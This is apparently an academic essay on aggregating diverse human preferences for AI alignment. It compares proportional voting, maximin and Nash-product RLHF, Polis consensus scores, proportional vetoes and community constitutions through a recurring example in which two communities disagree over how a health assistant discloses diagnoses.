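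This is the only one of the three rules that meets Chandak and colleagues' strongest standard. But it requires every vote before the first decision, so a system that receives new questions every day can't use it. Later research proved that no rule can always meet that standard when questions are decided as they arrive.

All three rules count every decision equally, so the minority could win on appointment reminders and lose on serious diagnoses. Chandak and colleagues suggest letting voters weight issues by importance. This would help, but it would also give voters a reason to exaggerate how much an issue matters to them. Chandak and colleagues also note that every proportional rule for such decisions leaves some incentive to misreport, and that changing the order of the questions can change the results of a rule that settles them one at a time.

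It also matters what counts as a decision. If each patient were a separate decision, the third patient would get the minority's policy because the first two had got the majority's, regardless of the third patient's own community. Fixed weights at least avoid this by treating identical cases alike.

### One model for the world or a vote of countries

Chandak and colleagues tested their rules on the Moral Machine data. Because models of individual respondents are so rough, they trained one model for each of 197 countries and used it to determine that country's votes. They compared the results with those of a single model trained on 100 responses from each country. The test had 100 rounds, each with 100 possible outcomes generated so that the countries would disagree. In each round, each country's approval vote went to the outcome its model ranked highest.

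The combined model chose the same outcome as a simple count of approvals in 84% of rounds. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly and left the countries at the 25th percentile better off. Although every country contributed the same number of responses, the combined model evidently did not balance their views and mostly followed the most popular one.

This was a small experiment on unusually divisive cases. Each country had one vote regardless of population, and people who disagreed with most others in their country had no model of their own.

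To test proportionality on real votes, one study collected anonymised ballots from US general elections in 15 counties in California and Colorado, and treated each office or ballot initiative as a decision. Compared with choosing the most popular option every time, Proportional Approval Voting made satisfaction more equal across voters and barely reduced the average. This is encouraging, although few voters would accept losing one race because they had already won another.

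### Matching answers to people's first choices

A chatbot can divide influence over a single question among groups by giving different answers at different times. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, group people by their favourite answer and compare how often the model gives that answer with the group's size. They define the level of population-proportional alignment as the lowest ratio of answer frequency to group size across all groups. If 30% of people like an answer best and the model gives it 15% of the time, that group's ratio is 0.5. The level is 1 when every group gets its full share and 0 when the model never gives some group's favourite answer.

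They set three further requirements, or axioms. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the model should favour it too. Moving an answer up someone's ranking should never make the model less likely to give that answer. A group that misreports its preferences should be able to raise the probability of its favourite answer only up to a limit that depends on the group's size. With their method, a group with share w can never raise that probability above (1 + w)/2, which is 65% for a group of 30%.

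Picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite answer would satisfy all of this perfectly. But the developer would need to know people's favourites, and pooled comparisons don't reveal them. In the health example, every pair of policies splits the 100 people 70 to 30. That would also happen if 40 people ranked the policies a, b, c, d, 30 ranked them a, c, d, b, and 30 ranked them b, d, c, a. Then (b) would be the favourite of 30 people and (d) of nobody.

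Kim and colleagues therefore use the totals to set an upper limit on the share of people who like each answer best. If an answer loses to some rival by 70 to 30, at most 30% of people can like it best. They find the lowest such limit for each answer and make its probability proportional to that limit. In the health example, the limits are 0.7 for (a) and 0.3 for each of the others, which add up to 1.6. The assistant would follow (a) 44% of the time and each other policy 19% of the time.

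Each community's favourite then gets 62.5% of its proportional share. The rest of the probability goes to (b) and (c), which nobody ranks first but which can't be ruled out from the totals. That may be good here, since both are compromises, but it happens only because the data are ambiguous, as the standard gives no credit to an answer that everybody ranks second.

A minority patient would still receive (a) 44% of the time. Proportional lotteries are fair to groups on average, but each patient gets only one draw.

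Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF's recommendation beat a random film in 78% of comparisons but had an alignment level of 0. Their method, at its most proportional setting, won 60% and reached a level of 0.49. Other settings win more comparisons but are less proportional. They also prove that no rule can always pick an answer that beats every rival by majority vote and also give every group part of its share.

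The gains were smaller in language models. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the favourite colours of 1,000 simulated people. The level reached only 0.09, compared with 0 for direct preference optimisation, a common training method, and the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. On ordinary instructions, with GPT-4.1 simulating the users, the level rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for preferences about style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for preferences about expertise. Win rates fell by less than one percentage point. The researchers attribute the weaker pattern to noise in GPT-4.1's labels, and consider measuring proportionality in language models an unsolved problem.

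### Replacing many rankings with a few

A developer could keep several reward models instead of merging everyone's preferences into one. A separate model for each of a million users would be too expensive, so in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask how well a few rankings can represent many. If a developer reduces 100 people's rankings to ten, each of the ten represents ten people.

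They define three kinds of proportionality, which the health example can illustrate:

- Positional proportionality concerns an option's place. If 30 people put (c) in their top two, at least three of the ten rankings must do the same.
- Pairwise proportionality concerns comparisons. If 30 people prefer (c) to (b), at least three rankings must put (c) above (b).
- Proportionality for solid coalitions concerns shared favourites. If 30 people put (c) and (d) above everything else, in either order, at least three rankings must do so too.

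The researchers prove that a developer can always achieve positional proportionality and proportionality for solid coalitions, with an efficient algorithm for each. Pairwise proportionality is sometimes impossible, but it is always possible when the options lie along a line and people like an option less the farther it is from their favourite. The health policies fit this description, and seven copies of the majority's ranking and three of the minority's together satisfy all three definitions.

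If the developer keeps only three rankings, each stands for 33.3 people, and a minority of 30 has no guaranteed place. Keeping four lowers that number to 25 and guarantees the minority a place. A developer who limits the number of reward models to save money therefore also sets the size below which a community may go unrepresented.

The representative rankings need not be ones that anyone holds. In one of the paper's examples, four people hold three different rankings, and a set of two rankings that none of them holds still satisfies positional proportionality. Halpern and colleagues have good reason to allow this, since requiring rankings that people actually hold can make all three kinds of proportionality impossible. But a ranking that nobody holds would be a poor record of a community's commitments.

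Someone still has to turn the representative rankings into a decision. If the ten reward models act as a jury and vote by majority on each answer, a group with seven models will outvote a group with three whenever they disagree. The results also assume that each person ranks every answer, but most raters compare only a few.

### Looking at the worst-off group

Proportional rules give very small groups very little. Under maximin, a group's size makes no difference, because the developer scores each option by the rating it gets from the group that likes it least, then picks the option with the highest score.

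Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply this to language models. They first sort people into a chosen number of groups, each with its own reward model, much as the study of Swiss rail travellers did. They then train the language model to maximise

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (drift from the starting model)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise it.

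In one experiment, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while the maximin version produced reviews that were positive and short. A later experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of users. When one group was ten times the size of the other, a single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices correctly 42% of the time, worse than guessing.

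A language model trained on that lopsided data beat the original model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The maximin model scored 57.5% and 60%, but it seems to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. It is therefore fairer to compare it with ordinary RLHF on equal groups, which scored 56% and 52%. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

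These groups were also fairly easy to satisfy together, because a review can be both cheerful and brief. But the two communities in the health example want opposite things, so any gain for one is a loss for the other.

### Between the total and the minimum

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a compromise between maximising the total and helping only the worst-off. It multiplies the groups' scores instead of adding them. To take account of population, one raises each group's score to the power of its share, which for the two communities gives

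(majority's score)^0.7 × (minority's score)^0.3

The product of the two groups' scores is low whenever either score is low. Raising one group's score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, and so does raising it from 50 to 100, so a gain of a given size increases the product more when it goes to the group with the lower score.

The table scores the health policies with the Borda count's points, from 3 for a first place to 0 for a last.

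| Policy | Each of the 70 | Each of the 30 | Total for all 100 | Weighted Nash product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) patient alone | 3 | 0 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) patient, with an offer to include family | 2 | 1 | 170 | 1.62 | 1 |
| (c) patient and family together | 1 | 2 | 130 | 1.23 | 1 |
| (d) family first | 0 | 3 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The total is highest under (a), and the Nash product is highest under (b). Maximin ranks (b) and (c) equally, whether the groups number 70 and 30 or 99 and 1.

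The Nash product depends on what counts as zero. In the table, a policy scores zero from anyone who ranks it last, so one person can veto it by reducing its product to zero. Adding a point to every score removes the zeros, and (b) then beats (a) only narrowly, by 2.66 to 2.64. Adding another point makes (a) the winner, by 3.80 to 3.67, although nobody's ranking has changed. In bargaining theory, zero stands for what each side gets if talks fail, but a developer who has only rankings must decide what that is.

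Maximin has a similar problem when the scores come from reward models, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score in the minority's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged, but the minority would look better off, and training would switch to raising the majority's scores. Developers need a common scale to tell which group is worst off, and people's choices between answers don't provide one.

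According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues learned a separate reward for each party in 2024 and trained one shared policy to maximise the total, the Nash product or the minimum of those rewards. The 2026 paper applies similar reasoning at an earlier stage, to decide how to divide a limited amount of human feedback among different people.

### Which compromises people prefer

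Moore, Choi and Levine (*Intuitions of Compromise*, 2024) asked people in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. One proposal might save two of the groups $101 per medical visit and the third $1, while another saved every group $51. The unequal proposal has the higher total ($203 against $153), but the equal one has the higher Nash product, which is the three savings multiplied together (132,651 against 10,201).

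When the Nash product and the total recommended different proposals, 67% to 76% of responses from participants who saw charts favoured the Nash product, and 11% to 18% favoured the total. Without charts, 54% favoured the Nash product and 17% the total. The charts matter because many people struggled with the numbers alone. When both methods recommended the same proposal, only 42% of responses without charts picked it, not much more than the 33% expected from guessing.

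One chart showed the total as an area and another showed the Nash product as a volume. Each could have nudged people towards the method it illustrated, but both increased support for the Nash product. Participants also preferred the Nash product to maximin and to the total with a penalty for inequality. Moore and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people preferred maximising the total to attending only to the worst-off.

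The word "compromise" may have influenced the answers, since it suggests that everyone should get something. People asked for the best policy might have cared more about the total. Because the groups were equal in size, the experiment can't show what people think a minority of 30% deserves, or whether they would weight the Nash product by population.

In practice, the two methods often give the same answer. Moore and colleagues applied both to existing datasets and found that they gave different answers in 0.7% of Moral Machine cases and 15% of cases in a collection of everyday moral dilemmas. They call these percentages rough because they depend heavily on how one assigns the numbers.

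### Tiny groups and harmful views

Maximin protects a single person as strongly as a community of 30. In the health example, one person with the minority's ranking would stop the other 99 from getting (a), and if the tie went to (c), the 99 would get their third choice. The formula that Chakraborty and colleagues use does not include group sizes, so if one small group gives every answer a low score, training could optimize for that group at every step.

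A minimum group size would limit this, but the developer still controls which groups exist by choosing how many to look for. If the developer looks for two groups, a community of 3% will probably end up inside a larger one and get no protection, while looking for 50 could let a handful of people with unusual tastes dominate. The population-weighted Nash product is less extreme, as long as no score is zero.

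Proportional rules avoid this problem but create another, because they give harmful preferences a share too. Suppose 2% of people prefer answers that insult a religious minority. A model that met Kim and colleagues' standard exactly would give such answers 2% of the time, while ordinary RLHF would nearly always suppress them. Averaging suppresses rare preferences, which is bad for minorities but also filters out many views that a developer should not repeat.

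Factual mistakes raise the same difficulty. If 10% of people believe that antibiotics cure colds, they aren't entitled to have a health assistant say so in one answer out of ten. Proportionality makes sense for disagreements about values among acceptable options, so somebody has to decide which disagreements are about values and which options are acceptable.

A developer could first exclude answers that are false or violate someone's rights, then apply a proportional rule to the rest. In the health example, this might remove (d), because telling the family first discloses a diagnosis without the patient's permission. There is a good case for removing (d), but it is also the minority's favourite. If the 70 alone decided what was acceptable, they could remove (c) as well, and the 30 would have a proportional share only in the choice between (a) and (b).

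## Rules that need every group's support or let a minority block

A community that mainly wants to prevent one particular decision may gain little from winning a proportional share of them. Under a proportional rule, the 30 people in the minority could win three of the assistant's ten policy questions and still lose the one about serious diagnoses. They might gladly give up all three wins to avoid option (a), in which the assistant addresses the patient alone.

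*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) compares a buffet with a set of binding guidelines. Guests at a buffet can ignore the dishes they dislike, so it is enough for each group to find something it likes. But if a university department adopts ten guidelines for supervising PhD students, everyone has to follow all ten. A group that got three of its proposals adopted may still strongly object to several others. A constitution for an AI system is more like the guidelines, since users can't choose which principles apply to them.

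Some rules deal with this by looking for options that every group supports. Others let a group strike out options it can't accept.

### Multiplying approval across opinion groups

The voting website Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees, then multiplies these shares together. Suppose opinion within the two communities is less uniform than before, and everyone says whether they approve of (a) and of (b), which adds an offer to include family.

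| Policy | Approval among the 70 | Approval among the 30 | Approval among all 100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) patient alone | 90% | 10% | 66% | 0.09 |
| (b) patient, with an offer to include family | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

Policy (a) has more supporters, but (b) has four times the product.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, estimate the share of each group that agrees with a statement as (number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2), so a group that hasn't voted yet counts as evenly split. If all 30 members of a group vote against a statement, the group's estimate is 1/32, or about 3%, and the product of all the groups' estimates can't rise above that however popular the statement is elsewhere. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that this is deliberate, so that a single small group united in opposition can keep a statement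 from scoring well. Group size makes no difference apart from the small effect of the added 1 and 2 in the formula.

The disadvantage is that the statements with high scores tend to be ones the groups already agree on. Huang and colleagues used this score with two opinion groups for Collective Constitutional AI, so the statements that ranked the common good against individual liberty dropped out.

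### How the choice of groups changes the result

The score protects a minority only if the algorithm puts its members in a group of their own. Suppose the algorithm divided the 100 people into two groups by how much they trust computers, and each group contained the same mix of the two communities. Approval of (a) would be 66% in both groups and approval of (b) would be 60%. The products would be 0.44 and 0.36, so (a) would win with the same votes.

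To find groups, Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements. It then tries dividing the participants on the map into two to five clusters and looks for the number that separates them best. A community that disagrees with everyone else about only one subject may not stand out on such a map.

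In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined the records of 119 Polis conversations. Three quarters of those with a recorded number of groups had just two. Polis updates its clusters as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order of events. When Gelauff clustered the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. The new numbers aren't necessarily better, but Gelauff could not reproduce the original groups from the published data, so a community that suspected the algorithm had overlooked it would have trouble checking. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social choice algorithm than by one from Polis.

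Developers can avoid clustering by naming the groups in advance. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) groups people by age, gender, religion, race and political party, and scores each response by its lowest approval in any group. This is the maximin rule applied to approval, and in the example (b) beats (a) by 60% to 10%. Splitting a group into two like-minded halves doesn't change the minimum, though it would square the group's effect on a product. The rule doesn't protect groups missing from the named categories, such as a small church.

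### A veto in proportion to size

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a rule that needs no list of groups. Any set of people who agree with one another can strike out some of the options, and larger sets can strike out more. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give the number of options that a group can veto as

(number of options × group's share of the population, rounded up) − 1

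With four policies, the 30 get one veto, because 4 × 0.3 is 1.2, which rounds up to 2, and subtracting 1 leaves 1. The 70 get two, because 4 × 0.7 is 2.8, which rounds up to 3, and subtracting 1 leaves 2.

Another way to see this is to give each of the 100 people slightly less than one token and require 25 tokens to strike out a policy. The 30 can strike out (a) and have about 5 tokens left. The 70 can strike out (d), telling the family first, and (c), addressing patient and family together, and have about 20 left. Even combined, the remaining tokens fall just short of the 25 needed to strike out (b). Policy (b) is therefore the only one in the proportional veto core, the set of options that no group can block. Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option, and that giving groups any more veto power could leave it empty.

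*k-Approval Veto* (2025) connects the idea to constitutional democracies, which protect individuals and groups from "overly bad outcomes" by limiting the majority's authority. The core makes that protection exact by excluding any option that too many voters rank last, which with four options means more than a quarter of them.

Aziz and colleagues extend the veto to sets of binding rules. A developer can pick a rule from the core, remove it from the list, and repeat until the set is complete. Checking whether an existing set respects every possible group's veto is computationally hard because there are so many groups. But a single community could easily check whether a published constitution had denied it a veto.

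### Vetoes over statements written by AI

An AI system can write any number of drafts of a compromise, and nobody can rank them all. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting a sample of drafts, asking a randomly chosen person which one they like least, deleting it, and repeating this with other people until one draft remains. The paper proves that the last draft is very likely to be in the core or close to it. The number of drafts and questions needed depends on how close it has to be, not on the size of the population.

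The researchers tested several rules on 100 simulated people and 100 statements about each of six political topics. Each rule used only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. A winning statement's score was the smallest share of the population that would have to be subtracted from every objecting group so that none could block it. A lower score is better. On abortion, the average score was 0.1% for a veto rule, 0.8% for the Borda count, and 1.1% for the Schulze rule, a majority-based method that the Habermas machine, an AI mediator, uses to choose among its drafts. Choosing the statement with the most first-place rankings averaged 8.7%, worse than choosing at random (6.1%).

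Language models that wrote their own compromise did almost as well as the veto rule, except when the researchers made all the voters conservative. In that case, the models' compromises on abortion scored between 11% and 28% (lower is better), depending on how much the researchers told them about the voters, while the veto rule stayed at 0.1%. A language model played every voter, so real conservatives might have reacted differently. But the result gives developers a reason to let people reject drafts instead of trusting a model to find common ground.

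### Blocking only what a group finds unacceptable

A ranking doesn't show whether a person could live with their last choice. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, therefore assume that people also say which options they accept. The aim is to decide which options have society's consent, and any number of them may pass. Under the paper's main rule for protecting minorities, the disapproval veto core, a group can block an option if it meets two conditions:

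- every member prefers more than a certain share of the options to it, namely 100% minus the group's share of the population;
- no member approves of it.

The required share for the 30 is 70%. They all prefer (b), (c) and (d), which are 75% of the policies, to (a), so they can block (a) if they all disapprove of it. They can't block (b), because they prefer only half of the policies to it.

For the 70, the required share is 30%. They can block (d), and also (c) if they disapprove of it. They can't block (b), because they prefer only (a) to it. If they find (c) acceptable, both (b) and (c) pass, and the developer needs another rule to choose between them.

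This version stops people from blocking options that they themselves accept, but it sets no minimum level of support. In the example, (b) would pass even if all 100 people disapproved of it. Dong and colleagues therefore propose an approval-weighted version, which compares the objectors with the option's supporters instead of the whole population. A group whose members all disapprove of an option can block it if

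(size of the group) / (number of people who approve of the option) > share of options the group does not prefer to it

If the 70 approve of (a), the left side is 30/70, or 0.43, and the right side is 0.25, so the 30 can block it. If the 70 also approve of (b), the right side for (b) is 0.5, and it passes. When more people disapprove of an option than approve of it, the left side is greater than 1 and the option always fails. At least half the population therefore approves of every option that passes.

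The weighting adds little to the power of small groups but a lot to the power of large ones. A group of 10 can be sure of excluding the worst 11% of options, a group of 30 the worst 43%, and a group of 49 the worst 96%.

### Results on five datasets

Dong and colleagues compared these rules with a simple majority threshold, under which an option passes if at least half the people approve of it. One dataset they used was OpenAI's CoVal, in which people ranked four AI responses to each of 319 ethical questions and could flag responses as unacceptable. In 50 cases, the majority threshold accepted a response that some group should have been able to block, while the disapproval veto core accepted a response without majority approval in 52.

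The majority threshold also failed a minority in 37 of 60 simulated decisions based on a survey about kidney patients, and in 115 of 600 synthetic elections. It never did so in nine real elections or 60 decisions based on the Moral Machine. The disapproval veto core accepted at least one option that lacked majority approval in every kidney, election and Moral Machine case.

The approval-weighted version cannot make either mistake by definition, so the data mostly show how often the simpler rules make them. Only the CoVal and election datasets recorded what people said they found acceptable. For the other datasets, the researchers generated approvals from models or formulas.

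In 175 of the 319 CoVal questions, at least one of the four responses was acceptable to every participant. Flagging was optional, so some participants may have disliked a response without flagging it. Even so, this suggests that a veto often leaves the majority only slightly worse off, provided the available answers are varied enough.

### How the list of options determines the veto

A group's veto power depends on how many options there are, so whoever lists them can give a minority a veto or take it away. Each row of the table shows Moulin's rule applied to a different list. Everyone's opinions stay the same across the rows, and each group opposes whatever it strikes out.

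| List of policies | Vetoes for the 30 | Vetoes for the 70 | Policy that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a), (b), (c), (d) | 1 | 2 | (b) |
| (a), (b), (c) | 0 | 2 | (a) |
| two versions of (a), with (b), (c), (d) | 1 | 3 | (a) |
| (a), (b), (c), with four versions of (d) | 2 | 4 | (c) |

A developer might remove (d) to protect patients' privacy. The majority would have blocked (d) anyway, but removing it takes away the minority's veto over (a). The 30 prefer two of the three remaining policies to (a), which is 67%, just under the 70% they need, so the majority gets its first choice. Under the approval-weighted version, the 30 could still block (a) because 0.43 is more than a third, but they would lose that power if the list shrank to two options.

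Adding duplicates is just as effective. If the list contains two versions of (a), the minority can strike out only one. A minority that controlled the list could do the same by adding versions of (d). It is therefore important to merge similar options before the vote, although a difference in wording that looks trivial to the majority may matter to the minority.

When a model writes the options, the rule uses how often the model writes each kind of option instead of a list. Chooi and colleagues see this as an advantage. If 1% of a model's drafts insult a minority, any group larger than 1% of voters can block the insults, because its members prefer the other 99%. Under the Schulze rule, which ignores exact duplicates, a slight majority that preferred the insult could make it win.

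But the drafts must come from a source that people accept as fair. Chooi and colleagues suggest using a neutral model, or picking people at random and having a model write from each person's point of view. The second method can remove a minority's veto, even though it sounds fair. If each of the 100 people contributed a draft of their favourite policy, 70% of the drafts would follow (a) and 30% would follow (d). The 30 people who favour (d) would prefer only 30% of the drafts to (a), far below the 70% they need. A model's default drafts could also remove the veto, since they rarely express traditional values.

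People who organise public consultations have similar power. In Gelauff's data, organisers wrote a median of 23 opening statements per conversation. They rejected about 45% of all statements participants submitted, though the share was lower in a typical conversation. A developer could limit this power by letting each community add options and by publishing the reasons for every removal.

### Rights that no vote can override

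A fixed right doesn't depend on the list of options or on how many people want it. If patients have a right to decide who hears their diagnosis, that rules out (d). If they also have a right to be asked whether to include relatives, that rules out (a) too. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, gives Rawls's reason for such limits, which is that gains for some people can't simply make up for severe losses to others.

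A right can protect a single person, including someone who disagrees with their own community, whereas a proportional veto works only if enough people object together. But someone has to write the right in advance, and the drafters of a list of patients' rights might never have thought of being left alone with bad news as a harm. With a veto, the 30 can raise that objection themselves.

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that rights can also conflict with what everybody wants. Suppose Ann and Ben each have the right to decide whether relatives attend their own appointment, and the clinic has room for only one family. Ann's first choice is for no relatives to come, but she would rather her family came than Ben's, because she thinks he relies on his too much. Ben's first choice is for Ann's family to come, because he thinks she needs them, and his second choice is his own family.

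Under Ann's right, "no relatives" ranks above "Ann's relatives", and under Ben's right, "Ben's relatives" ranks above "no relatives". But both prefer "Ann's relatives" to "Ben's relatives", so every outcome loses to another. The cycle disappears if the clinic ignores what each wants for the other. Ann then comes alone and Ben brings his family.

Ju (2004), in *Rights and Consent*, tries to avoid the paradox by weakening rights so that people can exercise them only with some degree of consent from society. This makes the paradox easier to avoid, but a right that needed the majority's consent would do little to protect a minority.

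### Deadlock and the status quo

Requiring every group's agreement can easily leave a society with no decision. Moulin's rule avoids this because an option always survives the vetoes, but it may be one that nobody likes. Suppose the three members of the minority's health council are choosing among four wordings for a leaflet. Each finds a different one of the first three offensive and accepts the other two, and all three members dislike the fourth. Each vetoes the wording that offends them, which removes all three wordings that had two supporters. If they each rank the fourth wording just above the one they vetoed, none of them can block it, and it wins. Dong and colleagues discuss a similar case. Their approval-weighted version would also reject the fourth wording, leaving the council with no leaflet.

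A majority could exploit the fact that an assistant has to do something even when no policy passes. Suppose it falls back on (a), its current behavior. Under the approval-weighted version, the 70 could block (b), (c) and (d) by saying they disapprove of them. The 30 would block (a), so nothing would pass, and the assistant would follow (a) anyway. Under the unweighted version, the 70 couldn't do this because they can't block (b). Dong and colleagues assume people report honestly, and leave open how well their rules would withstand this kind of strategy.

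A veto doesn't have to favour the status quo. In a procedure that Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978, every voter adds one proposal to a list that also includes the status quo. The voters then take turns striking out one option each, which can be the status quo, until a single option remains.

The danger is greater when the only options are a reform or no reform. Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* summarises work by Bouton and colleagues, who found that majority rule with a veto does better than unanimity when members have incomplete, private information about whether a reform is good. People with mild doubts can vote against the reform without stopping it, and keep the veto for serious objections. In the health example, someone in the minority could vote against (b) and still let it pass.

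Even when a veto rule produces a decision, that decision may be hard to carry out. Ianovski and Kondratev imagine 100 voters, of whom 60 rank one option first and a compromise second. The other 40 rank the compromise first and the majority's favourite last. The 40 can veto that favourite, so the compromise wins. That is a good result when choosing a meeting time or terms for ending an armed conflict, but a president chosen this way will face constant opposition from 60% of the public. Choosing how a health assistant behaves seems closer to choosing a meeting time, because people who find its behaviour unacceptable can stop using it.

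### Vetoes that block other people's protection

A group can also use a veto to block protections for others. In *A Disquisition on Government* (1851), the American politician John C. Calhoun argued that each major interest in a country should be able to block national laws. He defended slavery, and the interest he most wanted to protect was the slaveholding South. Similarly, 30% of a health assistant's users might try to block answers telling married women that they can see a doctor without their husband's permission. Moulin's formula would give them the same power as the 30 who object to (a).

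Individuals can abuse vetoes as well. In Bressen's *Preventing "Tyranny of the Minority"* (2007), a magazine column for people who live in cooperative communities, Laird Schaub says that members sometimes block decisions to protect a personal agenda, and that no group can be certain of preventing it. A proportional veto reduces this risk when there are few options. With four policies, a group needs more than 25 of the 100 people to block anything. With more than 100 options, however, one person can strike out their least favourite.

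As with proportional rules, developers could settle basic rights first and allow vetoes only among the remaining options. They could also ask groups to give reasons for their vetoes. Dong and colleagues require that every rejected option be traceable to a particular group that objects to it, so a developer would know whom to ask. The developer could then uphold a veto only if the group showed how the option affected its own members. The 30 could meet that test for (a) by pointing to their own patients. They would have a much weaker case for stopping the assistant from speaking alone with patients in the majority who prefer that.

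## Separate norms for separate communities, and dissenters within them

The minority in the health example has a good case for blocking (a), telling the patient alone, for its own patients but a poor one for anybody else. So perhaps the two communities don't need a common policy. The assistant could speak alone with the 70, who prefer that, and include the families of the 30, so that neither community outvotes the other. But separate policies can leave people who disagree with their own community worse off than a common policy would.

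### Living together without agreeing

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for separate norms. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, think much work on AI alignment assumes that rational people with enough time and information would agree on one set of values. They compare this assumption to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They assume instead that moral disagreement will last, because they see little sign that education, information or freedom from domination removes it.

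On this view, societies hold together because people have ways of managing conflict, such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, and because they share a sense of what is appropriate. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) had analysed this sense in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. People behave differently with friends, with family and at work, and they learn the differences from other people's approval and disapproval.

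An AI system that doesn't know its setting has to be cautious. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from technical support, so a model that can't tell which role it is in has to follow the stricter norms. Leibo and colleagues conclude that many specialised systems would work better than one universal system, even if the universal one were just as capable. But a capable model that knew its setting could presumably adapt, so this reasoning supports giving models context as much as it supports having many of them.

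Leibo and colleagues propose four principles:

- AI systems should have information about the setting they work in.
- Communities should shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Systems should keep learning from feedback.
- Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over what counts as appropriate, an arrangement known as polycentric governance.

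Their own reasoning makes the wider limits hard to justify. They argue that supposedly neutral principles always carry assumptions from the designers' moral tradition, and this must also apply to the safety rules they would leave to the base model's provider. They defend some shared rules, such as condemning war crimes, as practical protections for coexistence. That is reasonable, but a community that rejects a limit will still feel that outsiders imposed it.

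They also decline to draw a firm line between facts and opinions, although they accept that better information can settle some disagreements. A health assistant needs a firmer line, because a community can reasonably decide who is in the room for a diagnosis, but not what dose of a drug is safe.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, adopts the same four principles for a different reason. It argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Such systems could easily become paternalistic if one institution defined flourishing for everyone, so the paper calls for many legitimate centres of oversight. Its authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Krier also co-wrote the quilt paper, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent.

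Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that users have consented to from goals that someone else sets for them. A patient could, for example, ask an AI assistant in advance to remind her of her duties to her family if she is ever tempted to hide an illness. The assistant would be supporting a communal commitment because she had asked it to. The paper says that users and communities should both keep the power to decide what a system aims for. That principle alone doesn't settle whose decision counts when a user and her community want different things.

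### A constitution for each community

The Collective Intelligence Project, which co-organised Collective Constitutional AI, has tried community customisation. Its *Community Models* describes a tool that lets any group write a constitution for its own chatbot. Members propose principles and vote on them in Polis, and the tool keeps only those with high support in every opinion group within the community. For each question, the chatbot consults the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. The community can therefore shape the chatbot's behaviour without collecting the thousands of comparisons that a reward model needs.

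Sri Lankan journalists used the tool to ask for a chatbot that would explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English with local examples. Nigerian influencers wanted one that suggested community solutions before outside help. The Second Life Project is a community of people returning from long prison terms. Therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what their clients tell them, so standard advice to confide in a therapist can put these people at risk. In its constitution, the community therefore told the chatbot to recommend a lawyer before any contact with a parole officer. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this.

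All three groups finished their constitutions and got working chatbots, but made little use of the chatbots. CIP thinks this is because people mostly use chatbots alone and can get what they want from an ordinary one by describing it. Members also found it easier to agree that a chatbot should "be fair" than to identify what current models got wrong. CIP concludes that community constitutions would be more useful in schools, hospitals and courts, where an individual can't change the system's rules with a prompt.

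This is plausible, but the trials involved only personal chatbots, and a hospital usually serves several communities. If the 70 and the 30 wrote one constitution for their hospital, requiring support from every opinion group would probably exclude both (a) and (c), telling patient and family together. Communities are often hardest to separate in the institutions that most need common rules.

### One model, many models or layers of rules

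A developer could give each community its own model. The community could then inspect it, test it and refuse changes. But every model costs money to maintain, and a small community may not supply enough data to train one. Suppose the developer asks 30% of each community to choose between (b), the offer to include family, and (c). In the version of the example where 18 of the 30 members privately prefer (b), nine people would answer, and there is a 23% chance that most of them would prefer (c). In a community of 3,000 with the same split, 900 would answer, and the chance of a majority for (c) would be practically zero.

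A single model could instead serve everyone and receive a description of the user's community with each question, as in the Reddit experiments. It could use data from all the communities to learn what they have in common. But somebody has to supply the description, and if the clinic guesses it from surnames or addresses, the assistant will apply the minority's norms to people who have left the community or never belonged to it. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the information their approach needs often identifies people, and suggest safeguards such as processing it on the user's own device.

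The developer could also arrange the rules in layers, whether there is one model or several:

| Layer | Who sets it | Rule in the health example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for everyone | Lawmakers and the developer | A patient can always stop the assistant from telling relatives |
| Community default | Each community | (a) for the 70, (c) for the 30 |
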